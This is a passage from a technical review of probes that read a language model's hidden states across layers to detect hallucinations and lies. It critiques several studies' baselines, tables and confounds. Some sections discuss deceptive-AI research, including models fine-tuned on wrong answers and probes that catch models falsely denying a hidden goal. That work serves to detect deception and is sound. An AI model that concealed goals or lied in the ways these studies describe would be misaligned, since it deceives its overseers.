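If the best layer beats the endpoint, the middle layers hold useful information. If all layers together beat the best one, they hold more information than any single layer. But the results are evidence that the trajectory's shape matters only if the ordered classifier beats the unordered one. All four classifiers should also use the same tokens, the same training answers and a comparable penalty on large weights (regularisation).

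Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates its measured AUROC. Suppose 32 layers are equally good and each measured AUROC has a standard error of 0.014, as in a test with 500 answers of each kind. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would be about 0.03 too high on average. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but many of the disputed gains are also below 0.03.

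Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, come closest to making the full comparison. They ran three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prewritten answers from three datasets, with each answer labelled factual or hallucinated, and trained classifiers on the last token's hidden states. All but one of the rows below use a logistic regression for each layer.

| Input | Average AUROC |
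|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Best layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| All layers, predictions averaged | 0.944 |
| Five layers chosen by cross-validation, predictions averaged | 0.954 |
| All layers, combined by a learned attention network (CLAP) | 0.928 |

Moving from the last layer to the best one gains 0.034, while adding four more layers gains only 0.002 more. Averaging over all layers does worse than using the best layer alone, presumably because the weak layers dilute the strong ones. CLAP learns how much weight to give each layer for each input, so it could in principle exploit relations between layers, but it scored below the middle layer. The comparison is slightly unfair to CLAP, which had less training data per run and was designed for answers that the model generates itself.

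The five-layer average scored higher than the best single layer in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but only by 0.0004 to 0.0086. A stricter form of cross-validation changed the scores by up to 0.010, which is more than any of these gains. However, the best layer was chosen after the results were known, so the practical advantage of the five-layer average is that it doesn't require knowing the best layer beforehand. In a larger test with 25 models, it matched or beat the best layer in 72 of 75 cases.

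Averaging can produce such a gain without using shape at all. If five classifiers have errors of equal variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + 4ρ)/5

Averaging five layers cuts the variance by 40% if the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.5, but by only 8% if ρ = 0.9. The five chosen layers tend to be neighbours, such as layers 17 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, so their errors are probably strongly correlated.

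Regularisation made a bigger difference than extra layers. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, a stronger penalty raised the best layer's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957, and averaging five layers then raised it to 0.960. A study that tuned the penalty only for its multi-layer method could therefore report a gain of about 0.02 that came from the penalty rather than from using more layers.

These results may not carry over to answers that models generate themselves. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues took the direction between the mean hidden states of factual and hallucinated prewritten answers and applied it to the model's own answers. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. They compare this with 0.943 on the prewritten answers, but that figure comes from a full classifier. The direction alone scored about 0.82 on the same dataset with the base version of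 the model, so a fairer comparison is a drop from about 0.82 to chance.

### What layer differences can add

Many trajectory methods use displacements instead of hidden states, on the grounds that these show how the computation moves. For a linear classifier, displacements contain nothing that the hidden states lack. Suppose it multiplies each displacement dₗ by a weight vector vₗ and adds up the results. Since dₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ, the score is

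Σ vₗ · dₗ = v_{L−1} · h_L − v₀ · h₀ + Σ (vₗ₋₁ − vₗ) · hₗ

where the sum on the left runs from l = 0 to L − 1 and the sum on the right from 1 to L − 1. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of hidden states, so a linear probe that receives all the states side by side can compute exactly the same score. With only two layers, v · (h₂₀ − h₁₀) means giving layer 20 the weights v and layer 10 the weights −v.

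The same argument applies to any other fixed weighted sum over the layers, including the area under a curve, its second differences and its functional principal component scores. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because the displacements leave out the starting vector.

If a linear probe nevertheless does better with displacements than with concatenated states, the reason must be how it was fitted, most likely the regularisation. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 at each of two layers and a correlation of 0.95 between them. The variance of the difference is 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1. A probe on the states computes this difference with weights of 1 and −1, which add 1² + (−1)² = 2 to the usual squared penalty. If the difference is first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, a weight of √0.1, or about 0.32, gives the same output and adds only 0.1, which is 20 times less. The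 smaller penalty helps the probe if the change between layers is informative and hurts it if the change is mostly noise.

Nonlinear features can capture information that no linear probe can. As a hypothetical example of how this might matter for lies, suppose an early layer scores true statements 1 and false ones −1, and a late layer scores 1 if the model is about to answer "True" and −1 if it is about to answer "False".

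| Statement | Answer | Early score | Late score | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" (honest) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True | "False" (lie) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| False | "False" (honest) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| False | "True" (lie) | −1 | 1 | 2 |

If the four cases are equally common, each score alone has an AUROC of 0.5 as a lie detector, and so does every weighted sum of the two. The size of the change between the two scores separates lies from honest answers perfectly. This is about the best case for using a trajectory, because separating them requires both layers and a nonlinear feature.

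Real models may not require either. One layer might represent both the truth and the coming answer, in which case a nonlinear classifier at that layer would be enough. If a layer represents the instruction to lie along its own direction, a linear probe could read it directly. Lee and colleagues, who studied hallucinations but not lies, replaced the linear probe at the best layer with a small neural network. The AUROC changed by at most 0.002, so there was no sign of nonlinear structure in that layer that the linear probe had missed.

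### Differences, concatenation and one layer

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested the linear part of this argument using 22 detectors, 12 instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and six datasets. They ran all 22 detectors only on Llama-3.3-70B. On the other eleven models, they ran the most important detectors on two of the datasets, TruthfulQA and HaluBench.

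One of the detectors is their own layer-difference probe. It works as follows:

1. Take the hidden states at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth, and average each over the tokens of the response.
2. Subtract the states from one another in all six possible pairs.
3. For each pair, add the cosine between the two states and the length of their difference.
4. Train a logistic regression on the whole list.

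In Llama-3.3-70B, where a hidden state has 8,192 coordinates, the list has 49,164 entries. Much of it is redundant because all six differences can be computed from three of them. For example, the step from 60% to 80% is the sum of the steps from 60% to 70% and from 70% to 80%. Apart from the twelve cosines and lengths, the list therefore contains no more independent information than three hidden states.

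The next table gives AUROCs averaged over the twelve models. The concatenation probe joins the hidden states from 60%, 70% and 80% of the depth. The single-layer probe is SAPLMA, implemented here as a logistic regression on the last token at a layer chosen by cross-validation.

| Input to the probe | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between layers | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| Hidden states side by side | 0.718 | 0.883 |
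| One layer | 0.706 | 0.879 |

Taking differences did not help. On TruthfulQA, the difference probe did worse than concatenation for all twelve models, even though it used one more layer. It beat the single-layer probe for only one model, by 0.004. On HaluBench, the three probes practically tied.

Concatenation's lead of 0.012 over the single layer on TruthfulQA comes mostly from Qwen3-32B, where concatenation scored 0.817 and the single layer 0.706. This was also the only case in which Hussain and Kantarcioglu had to extract hidden states again after a numerical failure. Without that model, the lead is about 0.003. The probes also use different tokens, since SAPLMA reads only the last one while the others average over the response.

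A separate test on Llama-3.3-70B gives a somewhat better result for combining layers. Using all four depths gave an AUROC of 0.729 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.718 for the best of six individual depths. On HaluBench the figures were 0.915 and 0.898. Both gains held across ten random seeds. But SAPLMA, which reads a single layer at the last token, scored higher on TruthfulQA with the same model, at 0.751.

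HalluShift's cruder measure did much worse, scoring 0.43 on TruthfulQA and 0.31 on HaluBench, both below chance. It reduces the change in state between 60% and 85% of the depth to a single number based on the cosine between the two states. As with velocity and curvature, measuring how much the state changed worked less well than measuring the direction of the change.

The study covers only four depths between 60% and 85% of the way through the model, so it doesn't test a whole curve. It can't detect a true answer that forms at 40% and fades by 60%, or a change in the last few layers. It shows that taking differences among a few upper layers adds little to reading those layers directly.

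### How much of the signal is in the wording?

Four of the six datasets in *PARALLAX* put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt, which makes them an extreme form of teacher-forced benchmark. Hussain and Kantarcioglu therefore added a control that uses only the answers' text, not the model. It measures how similar the words of the hallucinated answer are to those of the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. This control reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

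The control is less clear-cut than it looks from these numbers. As written, its formula gives one similarity score per pair of answers, so it couldn't rank the correct answer above the hallucinated one. If the test instead compared each answer with the reference, a high score would be unsurprising, because the correct answer would be compared with itself. A classifier that sees the wording of an answer but not the reference would be a fairer control.

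The stronger evidence is a second test, in which the difference probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model generated its own answers to the HaluEval questions. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model's own mistakes are harder to detect than the prewritten ones, which ChatGPT produced. Either way, the score of 0.96 is weak evidence of how well the probe would work in use.

If the wording reveals the label, it also affects the comparison of layers. Every layer that represents the wording well will score highly, and adding layers can't improve much on a score already near 1. Lee and colleagues also used prewritten answers, including dialogues from HaluEval. They checked that answer length alone scored no higher than 0.61, but wording can reveal the label in many other ways.

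Some figures and descriptions in *PARALLAX* contradict one another. The text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, but the main table includes scores of 0.78 and 0.39. The layer probes' results are safer to rely on. They all scored 0.46 or 0.47 there, so they failed regardless of how many layers they read. The paper describes TruthfulQA as teacher-forced in one place and live-generated in another. For HaluBench, a diagram puts the text control at about 0.50, but the main table gives 0.77. If the higher figure is right, the wording could account for a good part of the probes' 0.88 there too.

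### Choosing the layer

The best layer varies with the model and the dataset, so a fair single-layer baseline needs a rule for picking it. The last layer is a poor default. In *DRIFT* (2026), which is unrelated to the difference probe of the same name in *PARALLAX*, the AUROC of single-layer detectors for Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 of 28 and then declined.

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proposed choosing a layer by its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its hidden states vary. They found that this dimension, summed over the test answers, rises in the first few layers and later falls. Detecting false answers works best a layer or two after the peak, and they choose the layer immediately after it. They then scored each answer by the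 intrinsic dimension of the hidden states near its own, expecting higher values for false answers. This gave an average AUROC of 0.746 on four question sets with Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.694 for the best alternative.

The method did poorly in later tests. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, obtained average AUROCs of only 0.53 and 0.56 with it on newer Llama and Mistral models. They found that the rule often picked a layer well short of the best one.

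Wang and colleagues' own rule also uses intrinsic dimension but estimates it for a whole dataset. For every hidden state at a layer, they find the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a space of dimension d, the average of ln(r₂/r₁) should be 1/d, so an average of 0.05 suggests about 20 dimensions. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve, which often has one peak in the middle and a higher one near the output. They suggest that the middle peak reflects abstract meaning and the late one the wording of the output. They therefore choose the first peak, skipping any peak if the curve climbs steadily to a higher value within the next few layers.

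They compared this rule with six others, using the same small neural network as the detector each time. The table gives average AUROCs for the four best-known or most successful rules. "Validation loss" means training a detector at every layer and keeping the one with the lowest error on separate data.

| Rule | Questions, Llama | Questions, Mistral | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
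| First effective peak | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Straightest path across tokens | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |

On question answering, the new rule hardly improves on validation loss, the usual way to choose a layer. Its advantage is clearer on summaries, especially with Mistral. It also takes about 10 seconds instead of 30 for all 32 layers of Llama, though the difference will rarely matter. For a study of curves, validation loss is probably good enough, provided the validation set resembles the test set.

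The rule also gives the shape of a depth curve a more modest use, which is to help researchers choose which layers to examine. The shape does not show whether an individual answer is false, because the curve describes a whole dataset.

Which token the detector reads can matter more than which layer. Llama often kept generating after it had answered, repeating itself or drifting off the subject. When Wang and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the first sentence instead of the last token, their rule's average AUROC on Llama rose from 0.725 to 0.875. On Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence, it rose only from 0.853 to 0.869. The gain on Llama is far larger than any gain *PARALLAX* or the mean-shift study found from adding layers. A multi-layer method that also reads more or better tokens therefore needs to be compared with a single-layer baseline that reads the same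 tokens.

### When training leaves its own mark

Even a perfect probe score at a well-chosen layer may have little to do with honesty. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes were then trained to distinguish the two copies' hidden states. Before fine-tuning, probes on the same material had reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84. Afterwards, they reached 1.000 by layer 3 in four models and 0.9997 in the fifth.

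As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random sets of data unrelated to the distinction between correct and wrong answers. Probes still distinguished these copies with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 onwards. Fine-tuning alone had evidently left a detectable trace in the hidden states.

The direction of this fingerprint had a low average cosine with the "honesty" direction, between 0.016 and 0.048, and Zolfaghari concludes that the two are largely separate. The low cosine doesn't settle whether they are, because the honest and dishonest copies are also two separately fine-tuned models. They should have their own fingerprint, which may point in a different direction from the one between the control copies. Comparing true and false answers within a single fine-tuned model would avoid this problem.

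The probes also failed on paraphrases. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions by swapping words, changing the sentence structure or translating them into another language and back, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari takes this to mean that the direction depends on the surface wording. But the same kind of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in four models when transferred from TruthfulQA to MMLU, which changes the wording far more. The paraphrase test may have differed from the others in some other way.

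The curve across layers is useful here because it casts doubt on what the probe detects. In *Representations in Motion*, true and false statements had not yet separated in the earliest layers, so a probe that succeeds at layer 1 is probably detecting something simpler than truth. A researcher who reported only the best layer would miss this. The experiment provides no evidence about statements a model knows to be false because, as Zolfaghari stresses, nothing shows that the dishonest copies still knew the correct answers.

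### The studies that report gains

Several studies report that using many layers works better than using one. Their baselines and measures differ a good deal, so the sizes of the gains below aren't strictly comparable.

| Study | Single-layer baseline | Gain from more layers |
|---|---|---|
| *MultiHaluDet* | last layer | about 5 points |
| Damirchi and colleagues | best of the top sixteen layers, last token only | 4 to 9 points of accuracy |
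| Zhang and colleagues | the same score at its best layer | 0.01 to 0.11 AUROC |
| *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) | best single layer | 1.8 to 4.8 points |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | best of six layers | 0.011 and 0.017 AUROC |
| Lee and colleagues | best layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.002 AUROC |

The 5-point gain in *MultiHaluDet* is the easiest to explain away because it is measured against the last layer, not the best one. In the mean-shift study, switching from the last layer to the best one raised the AUROC by 0.034, so a better choice of layer might account for much of the gain.

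The full method of Damirchi and colleagues also applies a much larger classifier to every token, so depth accounts for only part of its lead. The ICR Probe of Zhang and colleagues beats SAPLMA by an average of 0.025 across their twelve pairings of model and dataset. When Lee and colleagues ran the ICR Probe on their own data, it scored 0.578, far below even the last-layer probe. They caution that its designers intended it for generated answers, so the low score doesn't refute the original result, but it shows that the advantage depends on the setting.

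*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* is the strongest evidence that one layer isn't enough. Its multi-layer method beat the best single-layer version in every model tested. The paper attributes the gain to different layers supplying different information, with grammar coming from early layers, facts from middle layers and the form of the output from late layers. But averaging out the errors of several noisy readings could produce the same gain. Retraining the detector on shuffled layers would at least show whether their order contributes anything.

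All these studies are about correct and incorrect answers. *Representations in Motion* classifies lies using three projections at every layer, but reports no single-layer baseline. Other recent lie detectors also combine layers. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trains probes for knowing falsehoods on six layers between 30% and 90% of the depth. The most flexible probe processes all six layers and many tokens together. It distinguished false denials of a hidden goal from true denials in the same words with an AUROC of 0.995.

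Part of that success may come from the size of the training set, about 153,000 transcripts, or from reading many tokens, rather than from the number of layers. The true and false denials also came from two separately trained models. The probe wasn't trained on either model, so it can't have memorised their individual traits, but a constant difference between the two models' scores would produce the same result. Since Hollinsworth and colleagues have released their data, researchers could retrain the probe on one layer at a time and see how close it gets to 0.995.
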